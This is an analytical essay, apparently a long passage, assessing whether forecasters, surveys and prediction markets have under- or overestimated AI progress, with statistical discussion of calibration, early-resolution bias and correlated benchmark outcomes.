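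The forecast for 2027 might still be scored as accurate. Many panellists who gave low probabilities noted that the prize's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. If the Institute waits for the award, the question for 2027 will resolve No, and a forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01. If it counts the solution itself, and the solution holds up, the same forecast will score 0.81. Some of the low probabilities may also have reflected the waiting period more than doubts about AI.

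### What an unfinished question can show

Several of these questions are about the highest score AI will have reached by a certain date. That record can only rise, so once it passes a forecast, we know the forecast was too low. If the record is still below the forecast, we can't yet judge the forecast, because the record may pass it before the deadline.

An early count will therefore show pessimistic errors before optimistic ones. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts of year-end records, of which five will turn out too low and five too high. By October, the records may have passed three of the five low forecasts. An analyst who counts only the settled errors will find three pessimistic errors and no optimistic ones, even though the panel isn't biased in either direction. Charles Dillon's 2021 analysis of Metaculus date questions had the same problem.

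Scores on FrontierMath passed the forecasts for 2028 and 2031 years early, so those forecasts can no longer turn out to be right. Revenue can fall, however, so the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion could in principle still be right at the end of December. We can't tell from a list of forecasts that were passed early how often the panel was too low.

Two of the questions in the table have closed, on FrontierMath and on AI-assisted work in 2025. Both outcomes fell between the experts' medians and 75th percentiles. Linear interpolation puts them at about the 74th and 71st percentiles of the experts' forecasts, respectively. The experts underestimated progress on both questions, but a calibrated forecaster regularly makes errors of this size.

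### Todd's own forecasts

Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype, but when he reviewed the article in October 2026, he concluded that he had expected too little progress. He was right that the main sources of progress would keep working, including training larger models, giving models more time to reason and building them into agents. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. By his count, about three of the article's informal predictions for the end of 2026 were on track, and three or four were too slow.

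He scored five of his later, formal forecasts. Three outcomes were within his ranges or on course to be, and the other two were far above them. He had forecast a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, roughly double the panel's medians, and in October this seemed on track. If it proves right, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts will have been much too low. His forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year may be too high, since that is more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August.

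Todd's most striking miss is on FrontierMath, where he says he forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and the score reached 94% by September. He has probably attached the forecast to the wrong year, because the panel's question asked about 1 January in 2026, 2028 and 2031, not the end of 2026. He also says he was more bullish than most. A forecast of 32% is just above the experts' median for 1 January 2026, which was 31%. Their median for 1 January 2028 was 55%, which implies about 43% for the end of 2026, so 32% would have been less bullish than most for that date. If 32% was his forecast for the start of 2026, the score to compare it with is 40.7%, and he was off by 9 percentage points instead of more than 60. His forecast of 97% for 2030 still looks much too slow, since AI came within three points of it four years early.

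Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the older trend and the newer one. He also treated benchmark gains as additive when they were closer to multiplicative, so that going from 10% to 20% was about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%. This second correction helps only with low scores, because a score of 60% cannot double. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

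### Did superforecasters do worst?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The panel's median forecasts support his conclusion about the public but not the one about superforecasters.

Superforecasters and experts made similar forecasts for FrontierMath, both well above the public's. The superforecasters' median forecast for the time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The $90 billion revenue forecast was too low, but Todd gives no expert median to compare it with. The evidence that superforecasters are worse than experts at predicting AI comes mainly from the 2022 tournament, which had few AI specialists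 and only four highlighted AI outcomes.

Todd may still turn out to be right about them. Across the panel's first three waves, experts tended to expect more progress wherever the two groups disagreed, and most of those questions are still open. Self-driving taxis will be a good test because the forecasts are so far apart. The median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with 5% for the public and 7% for experts.

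Todd's evidence about expert forecasts also depends on which experts he chooses. He cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. The panel's experts thought AI would more likely than not do this by 2040. If the September 2026 solution holds up, both groups' forecasts were far too late.

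The company leaders are harder to rank because most did not give probabilities or measurable quantities. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk calling it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Neither statement has agreed resolution criteria. Todd's rule of thumb is that events the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. If an event took 18 months, the forecast was too optimistic by a factor of three. That error is smaller than the experts' error on FrontierMath, where AI scored 75% in less than a quarter of the time the experts had allowed.

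Todd's results also depend on which questions he chose. By May 2026 the panel had completed eight waves of five or six questions each, and his comparison concentrates on a handful of them. He was a panellist and knew the questions first-hand, but he picked them after seeing many of the outcomes, for an essay arguing that almost everyone had expected too little. Much of his selection covers mathematics and programming, where AI progressed unusually fast. A full scoring would also include subjects such as employment, where he agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little change.

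### How the panel changed its mind

In the eighth wave (April and May 2026), the Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The table shows the average answers of people who took part in both waves.

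| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which closed half of the gap between the two groups. In 2025 the superforecasters' most common answer was that AI would matter about as much as credit cards, and by 2026 it was that AI would matter about as much as electricity. Although the averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than one point, compared with 15% who raised theirs by that much.

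These changes are small compared with the errors on FrontierMath. That may be reasonable, since AI can be better at mathematics than expected without hospitals or schools adopting it any sooner. Assuming human-level AI arrives this century, the median expert in the same wave still didn't expect it until 2050, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. The Institute's demanding definition required a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do.

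### When will AI match the superforecasters?

The Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting future events. In February 2026 the Institute published the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters. The panel's superforecasters again expected the fastest progress, with a median of 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public.

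All three dates were later than the Forecasting Research Institute's own projection. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* had extended the trend in AI scores and projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with news search. The Institute's test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is not good evidence of a difference. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since there may be too few questions to tell them apart. The Institute says that the results fit parity better than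 superiority.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts in the comparison were two years old. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new ones. The Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally do better in teams that keep revising. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction market prices. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions.

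Some panellists had raised similar doubts when they made their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes several from the Institute's full report. One warned that with so many AI systems taking the test, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. Others thought that the questions on weather, sport and finance suited AI because it can look up so much data. So panellists who forecast an early date didn't always have a high opinion of AI's judgement.

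Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but its point about the old baseline is strong. Metaculus avoids that problem by running a contest in which AI systems and people forecast at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The professionals still did better as individuals in the 2026 contest, where four of the ten beat every bot.

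Contests like these have changed some observers' minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says they are now close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further, saying that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He relies partly on the ForecastBench result, so his view is not independent evidence of parity.

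The Metaculus contest makes it more likely that all three groups on the panel chose dates that were too late. However, the groups were predicting when AI would beat the superforecasters, and a statistical tie does not show that it has. The Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline, though Good Judgment expects the new baseline to go out of date in the same way.

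## Which scorings find no lean, or find that forecasters expected too much?

The panel's experts have mostly underestimated AI progress so far, but not all scorings show this. Prediction markets overestimated the chances of technology events, AI progressed more slowly than the scenario *AI 2027* described, and an early review of AI researchers' forecasts found no lean.

### A million forecasts on prediction markets

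A group led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University scored 1,014,122 forecasts from the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi, the play-money market Manifold, and Metaculus. The forecasts spanned ten years and 12 subject areas, and looked from a few hours to several years ahead. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were well calibrated overall, even when only a quarter of a contract's term had passed. But the probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

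The published paper is more cautious than its preprint. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, says that calibration persists across subject areas despite systematic biases, and that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), omits that claim and reports systematic over- and underestimation in highly consequential areas.

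For AI, those errors matter more than the overall result, because most prediction-market contracts are about other things. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 210,608 Kalshi contracts, 63% of which concerned sports or cryptocurrency prices. Good calibration on subjects like these can make a platform well calibrated overall even if its AI forecasts are not.

The abstract and the press reports give the direction of the technology error but not its size. They also don't define "technology", which could include rocket launches and new phones as well as AI. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter to anyone planning for AI, but an error of ten points would be closer to Charles Dillon's 2021 finding that Metaculus forecasts on binary AI questions were about 16 points too high.

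AI probably makes up only a small part of the data from the real-money markets. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) sorted potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found only dozens about AI, with $25 million traded on which companies would have the top models on certain dates. Some company always has the top model, so traders can overrate one company without expecting too much of AI as a whole. Manifold and Metaculus also host questions about benchmark scores, which are more informative about the pace of progress.

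Good calibration would not prove that the markets know much about AI. Decker (2026) therefore compared Brier scores in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* and found that market prices consistently beat every alternative he tried except sports-betting odds. He doesn't report a separate result for AI.

### How market prices can be too high when benchmark forecasts are too low

Most contracts ask whether a named event will happen by a certain date, and usually it doesn't. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that 74% of the Yes/No markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved No. If traders hedge towards 50% when most markets resolve No, the average price will be too high, as may have happened on the binary questions that Dillon scored.

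Traders do seem to price distant events too close to 50%. Le converts each price into log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No) and estimates the slope to multiply it by so that prices match what happened. A slope of 1 means that prices are about right, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%. For Kalshi contracts with more than a month to run, the average slope was 1.32. If prices have no overall tendency to be too high or too low, this means that an event priced at 20 cents has a real chance of about 14%, and one priced at 80 cents has a chance of about 86%. In a category made up mostly of unlikely events, the 20-cent contracts outnumber the 80-cent ones, so prices are too high on average.

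That could explain the technology result without anyone being wrong about technology. This is still a guess, because Le has no separate category for technology and estimates that about half of the variation in his slopes is noise. Another possible cause, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, is that people with a stake in AI companies may try to move prices to influence what others believe about AI.

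Deadlines cause a different problem, because one price reflects both whether an event will happen and when. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that date traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 cents, and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely but probably not within a week. In 282 similar sets of contracts, all on geopolitical conflicts, Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

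Forecasts of AI companies' launches have the same structure. Suppose traders give a company a 30% chance of releasing its next model by the end of March, 50% by April, 70% by May and 85% by June. The company releases it in July, so all four contracts resolve No, and the prices were too high by an average of 59 percentage points. The model then scores 80% on a benchmark where forecasters had expected 65% by the end of the year. Someone who counts each forecast separately will find four optimistic errors and one pessimistic error, but the four optimistic errors are all about the company's schedule, and the pessimistic one is about what the model could do.

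Such data sets have a known flaw that would make forecasts look too low. If a researcher downloads every resolved question in August 2024, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be included only if the answer is already Yes, because it can't resolve to No before the deadline. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured the effect on 2,018 Metaculus events. Only 35 had resolved early, with deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of Yes answers by 1.47 percentage points at any given forecast. If Gilead's group kept questions of this kind, the true overestimate for technology is somewhat larger than the one they found.

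The study is therefore a good reason to assign a lower probability to a technology event happening by a deadline. It is much weaker evidence about whether people expect too much of AI's abilities, because it pools forecasts about capability with forecasts about launches and other events.

### How fast has AI moved compared with AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI fully automates programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%.

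The pace multiplier compares how far AI has moved along the scenario's path with how much time has passed. A value of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as the scenario. In the scenario, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication. A simple calculation gives a multiplier of two divided by six, or about 0.33.

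The AI Futures Project also used the multiplier to move the scenario's later dates. The scenario had programming fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after it came out. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so full automation would come in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, the dates would be roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. But the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow. In its model, which started from the 65% figure, the two events come in mid-2028 and mid-2030.

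Results for individual predictions varied widely around the overall figure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, and so did the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. That estimate fell short partly because the scenario started from a figure for the start of 2025 that the project has since lowered.

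Some of the grades depend on the graders' choices. METR's time horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in a graph the team had published with an error. The averaging method also matters. Averaging over categories of prediction gives between 58% and 66%, while treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project considers the second method a worse indicator, although it would have made the scenario look better.

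The scenario's predictions were too fast on the whole, but the median forecasts behind it may not have been. A scenario has to follow one path, and the most likely path is often faster than the median forecast, because a technology expected within a few years can arrive decades late but not decades early. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never, the most likely year is 2027 but her median is 2029. If she writes a scenario in which the milestone arrives in mid-2027, and it arrives in mid-2029, progress will have run at about half the scenario's pace even though her median was exactly right.

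The forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, show a similar gap. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both were later than mid-2028, the date the AI Futures Project got by slowing the scenario down to match the evidence.

This defence is weaker for predictions only a few months ahead, because the most likely value and the median should then be close together. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified proved too high within months, and respondents to AI Digest's survey also overestimated scores on that benchmark, so this looks like real over-optimism.

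The July revision suggests that progress sped up in 2026. If the two figures are averages since April 2025, covering about 9 and 15 months, then progress in the last six months ran at about 90% of the scenario's pace. This estimate is rough because some of the increase may come from late information about 2025.

### AI researchers and dated milestones

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked AI scientists when machines would be able to do 32 specific things, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay, and 352 replied. Scott Alexander checked their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. For each milestone, he compared the year by which the typical expert gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding with his best estimate of when it first did. He judged the experts' forecasts "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than expected and six later, and the outcome fell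 outside the experts' 90% range only once, on the video game *Angry Birds*.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and the results were much worse. The table shows some of the milestones.

| Milestone | Median year, 2016 survey | Median year, 2022 survey | Year reached, as judged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not reached |
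| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not reached |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not reached |

Alexander's count for 2016 is balanced, but the milestones that were due by 2023 suggest that forecasters expected too much. Eleven of the 32 milestones had median dates of 2023 or earlier. AI reached two of these in the expected year, three up to a year late, and none early. It had not reached the other six, though one of those was due in 2023, which wasn't over yet. If the medians had been accurate and the milestones independent, the chance of so few arriving on time would have been about 3% to 5%.

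The six milestones that AI reached early all had a median forecast date of 2026. Nine others with the same median date had not yet been reached, but in 2023 it was too soon to call them late. The experts had therefore expected too much on the milestones that were already due, while the milestones due in 2026 could only show that the experts had expected too little. The two kinds of error happened to balance when Alexander counted them.

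The grading is also uncertain. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey marks transcribing accented speech and turning a video into a three-dimensional model as reached, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet reached. Without them, the 2016 survey has four early milestones instead of six.

When Alexander was writing in 2023, nine of the 32 milestones in the 2022 survey had come earlier than the experts' median date. None had come later, but hardly any could have, because the earliest median date was 2024. A better test is how early the milestones came. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If their forecasts were accurate, only about three of the 32 should ever arrive that early.

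Three of the nine had happened before the survey. An AI system beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the experts surveyed in 2022 predicted that milestone for 2027. Respondents may have assumed that Grace would not ask about something AI could already do. But ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, reached five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. A confusing questionnaire can't easily explain those five errors, although they count as fewer than five independent mistakes because one system reached all five milestones.

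Alexander's explanation is that many experts had no firm view and gave an answer that sounded reasonable. He cites Platt's Law, which says that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about 30 years away. In the six years between Grace's surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if the experts had put the milestones the same number of years away both times. Dates chosen this way look accurate if progress happens to match them, and the experts of 2016 may have been lucky.

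Experts' answers also changed with the wording. In 2016, their median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. When Grace asked when every occupation would be automated, which she regarded as the same question, the median was 2138. The order in which experts in 2022 expected milestones to arrive correlated only weakly with the actual order, at about 0.1 to 0.2.

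Progress in mathematics has since made both surveys look more pessimistic. Ajeya Cotra thought in August 2026 that AI had met the spirit of her forecast about publishing in a top mathematics journal. If that also satisfies Grace's milestone on proving theorems, it came 40 years before the 2016 survey's median date and 11 years before the 2022 survey's. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 still gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, but by Benjamin Todd's account AI solved one of those problems in September 2026.

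A miss of 28 years is limited evidence, because it is a single outcome on a subject where AI has done unusually well, and a median of 2054 still allows some chance of success by 2026. The 2016 survey will soon be a fairer test, since 28 of its 32 median dates fall in or before 2026. Once that year is over, anyone who grades the list again can count both late and early arrivals for nearly all the items.

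### Ranges that are too narrow in both directions

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website to forecast AI progress and give ranges for their answers. The ranges were too narrow, with some readers expecting too much progress and others too little. This supports the view that overconfidence is a bigger problem than lean.

But misses on both sides can hide individual leans, as in Thomas Hamill's example of the three students. If half of Carlini's readers always expected too much and the other half always expected too little, each reader would lean strongly, but the pooled results would not show it. An analyst would have to follow each reader across many questions to separate the two faults.

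Overconfidence also can't explain all of the evidence. Le found that market prices for distant events were too close to 50%, which is underconfidence. A group's probability can be too cautious even when its members are overconfident, because confident forecasts in opposite directions cancel out. If half of a group says 95% and the other half says 15%, the average is a cautious 55%.

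## How much can a few dozen resolved questions show?

Apart from the prediction-market data, assessments of AI forecasts rely on few outcomes: four highlighted AI results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, five benchmark scores from AI Digest's survey, and 69 questions from Prieto's tournament analysis. Sets this small can miss a real bias in the forecasts or show one that isn't there, either by chance or because of how the questions were selected.

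### Questions that resolve early

Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance to each of 200 events, and 50% is the correct probability for every one. The deadline has passed for 100 of the events, and 50 of those happened. The other 100 have a ten-year deadline, and 15 of them have happened in the first three years. Those 15 questions have resolved Yes, while the other 85 stay open because the events could still occur. An analyst who collects every resolved question now has 65 Yes answers out of 115, or 57%, so the forecasts look seven points too low even though they were correct.

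*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* reproduces this effect in a simulation of 100,000 events, with a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each. At any moment before the last deadline, even this forecaster's probabilities look too low. The paper's real data cover 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events. The 35 events with deadlines after the data collection were enough to shift the measured calibration by about 1.5 points. One of them was the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which had a deadline of September 2026.

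Analysts can avoid this problem by keeping only the questions whose deadlines had passed when they collected the data, even if that means discarding known answers. In the invented example, this leaves the 100 due questions and gives the correct figure of 50%. Asking forecasters for the chance of the event in each year is better still, because analysts can then score the first three years without waiting for the other seven. Metaculus corrects for the problem in its public track record, but people who download the raw questions have to filter them themselves.

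Among the AI scorings, this problem most affects questions that ask for a date, because they can be scored early only if the event has already happened. Dillon noticed this with the seven resolved date questions in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), so he also counted how many should have resolved by then. The tournament's question about Olympiad gold also asked for a date, and the Forecasting Research Institute could score it in 2025 only because AI had won gold that July. The result is weaker without that question. If the three remaining benchmark outcomes were independent, calibrated forecasters would do as badly as the experts 12% of the time, up from 4% with all four outcomes, and as badly as the superforecasters 0.8% of the time, up from 0.1%. AI Digest's survey and Prieto's tournament avoid the problem because every question they scored had reached its date.

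Early resolution may also distort the forecasts, in the opposite direction. Metaculus awards points soon after an event happens, but forecasters who said No have to wait until the deadline. A forecaster who prefers to get points sooner therefore has a reason to state a higher probability than she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening by the deadline, including a 20% chance of happening early, and she values an early score 50% more than a late one. Under the Brier score, her best answer is 36%.

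In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) looked for this effect in Metaculus data, excluding questions that weren't yet due. They compared 775 events that had a scheduled date with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters said 25%, the scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question.

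The gap may exist because people overrate the chance of change, rather than because they are impatient. Events that can happen at any time are mostly changes to the status quo. Impatience also explains little of the 16-point overestimate on Dillon's binary questions, which had a median horizon of 77 days. Over that period, even a forecaster who cared half as much about a score a year away as about an immediate one would raise a 27% forecast only to about 30%.

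### Counting directions

The sign test is the simplest way to check whether forecasts lean too high or too low. It counts how many results fall on each side of the median forecast. If each result is equally likely to land above or below the median, the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. In AI Digest's survey, four of the five benchmark results were above the median, and the probability of four or more landing there by chance is 19%. Four or more below the median would have been equally strong evidence of a lean, so the two-sided p-value is twice as large, 0.375.

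That is not evidence for or against a lean. Even five out of five would have given p = 0.0625, so no result on five questions could have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 questions, at least 15 would have to fall on the same side to pass (p = 0.04). If forecasters really were too low three times out of four, 20 independent questions would pass the threshold only 62% of the time.

The sign test also gives a 0.7-point miss on FrontierMath the same weight as a 20-point miss on Cybench. If the RE-Bench result had been 1.09 instead of 1.13, the count would have been three to two and the p-value 1, though the forecasts' accuracy would have barely changed.

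One way to account for the size of the errors is to divide each benchmark's gain over the year by the gain that the median forecast implied. Using Epoch AI's figures for the scores before o3, the ratio is about 0.8 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.0 for FrontierMath, 1.1 for RE-Bench, 1.4 for OSWorld and 1.7 for Cybench. On average, AI gained about a fifth more than the forecasts implied. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger errors more weight, yields a p-value of 0.31, or 0.44 if SWE-bench Verified starts from o3's 71.7%. The best estimate is that the forecasts modestly underestimated progress, but five questions can't distinguish this from luck.

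Counting how many forecasts were too high or too low can show the opposite bias from averaging the errors. A forecaster who is one point too high on nine benchmarks and 30 points too low on the tenth looks too optimistic by count but too pessimistic on average. The tenth benchmark matters more than the other nine to someone preparing for surprises.

### When one advance decides many questions

Both tests assume that the questions are independent, but benchmark results aren't, because one advance can raise many scores at once. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are good at both mathematics and programming. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, the reported scores on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified jumped.

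Researchers in education have the same problem. Students in one seminar share a teacher, so testing 20 of them reveals less about a teaching method than testing 20 students from different seminars. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, which is 1 + ρ(m − 1) for groups of m students whose results have a correlation of ρ. If all n questions in a forecasting study form one such group, dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

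Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3, the result is 20/6.7, or about 3. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 4. The table shows other cases, including sets the same size as the survey's (five benchmarks) and Prieto's (69 questions).

| Average correlation (ρ) | 5 questions | 20 questions | 69 questions | Limit for any number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
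| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last column is 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand questions give no more information than 3.3 independent ones, so adding more benchmarks of the same kind soon stops helping.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for the errors in AI forecasts, but the benchmark scores themselves are strongly correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from earlier research. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores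 on ten benchmarks.

Putting those numbers straight into the formula would be a mistake, because forecast errors are probably less correlated than benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations, since the newer model is better at almost everything. Forecasters already expect this improvement, so that part of the correlation doesn't affect their errors. The 2025 survey is consistent with a lower correlation between errors, since the forecast was much too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

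Even a small correlation between questions matters, though. In Prieto's tournament, 15 of the 32 benchmark results fell in the top quarter of their forecasts, where about eight would be expected. If the questions were independent, that excess would be 2.9 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be luck. An average correlation of 0.1 doubles the standard deviation, so the excess is only 1.4 standard deviations, and an excess at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. A small correlation also weakens the evidence that forecasts on Dillon's binary questions were too optimistic. He calculated a 2.5% chance of so few developments occurring, and an average correlation of 0.05 would raise that to roughly 12%.

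Metaculus also assumed that the questions were independent when it simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd. If the simulation had used correlated outcomes, its scores would have spread more widely, and the crowd's actual score would be even weaker evidence about its calibration.

Shared causes affect rankings of forecasters too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who has to answer many questions about US politics in 2025. She can guess who will win the presidential election and answer everything else as if that guess were certain. She fails completely half the time, but otherwise she will probably beat a more careful rival. A high place on AI Digest's leaderboard could likewise reflect one correct guess about reasoning models, which would have improved several forecasts.

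Some outcomes also appear in more than one study. The expert panel, Benjamin Todd's review and Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 all include FrontierMath. The forecasters were different, but their pessimistic errors on FrontierMath largely reflect the same surprise, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

### Questions that drop out

Some questions never get a score. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because a data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question relied on a false assumption. Before April 2023, it used Ambiguous for both cases.

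Dropping questions for reasons unrelated to AI progress shrinks the sample but doesn't bias it. Sometimes, though, the reasons are related. A few questions have no clear way to resolve No, so they either resolve Yes or are annulled, and scoring only the Yes answers makes forecasts look too low. Discarding questions about events that had already happened has the opposite effect. Metaculus resolved one question as Ambiguous because, unknown to its author, the event had happened before the question opened. Doing this with AI questions would remove cases in which people had underestimated what AI could already do. Katja Grace's 2022 survey of AI researchers included such cases, and they made up three of the nine milestones that came earlier than expected.

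An analyst can check how much a missing answer could matter by calculating the result for each possible answer. AI Digest's question about persuasion went unscored, and on the other three risk questions the median probabilities were too low by an average of 48 percentage points. With the persuasion question included, the forecasts would still have been too low on average, by 51 points if it had resolved Yes and by 26 if it had resolved No.

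Dillon's result is fairly robust to missing answers. Nobody resolved about 40 of the overdue questions. If those were all binary and had the same average forecast as the questions in the sample, about 24 would have had to resolve Yes to cancel the optimistic lean, compared with 11 of the 41 that Dillon could score. This calculation is harder for the 42 questions missing from Prieto's set, because some weren't yet due.

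### Ceilings

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and faulty problems often lower the real limit. If Epoch AI's estimate of the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified is right, the highest legitimate score is between 90% and 95%. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was 88%, so the result could have beaten it by at most 2 to 7 points, but could have fallen short by 33 points if the record had stayed at 55%. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark in the survey where the forecast was too high, and it was also the one where the result had the least room to exceed the forecast.

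Score ceilings become a bigger problem as benchmarks age. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, meaning scores were too close to the limit to show further progress, and that older ones were saturated more often.

The range of a Metaculus question can limit what forecasters predict or how the result is recorded. When a result lands above an open upper bound, Metaculus records only that it was higher, so an analyst learns the direction of the error but not its full size. Older questions had closed bounds, which prevented forecasters from putting any probability outside the range. Metaculus' 2023 scores for continuous questions probably include both kinds of question.

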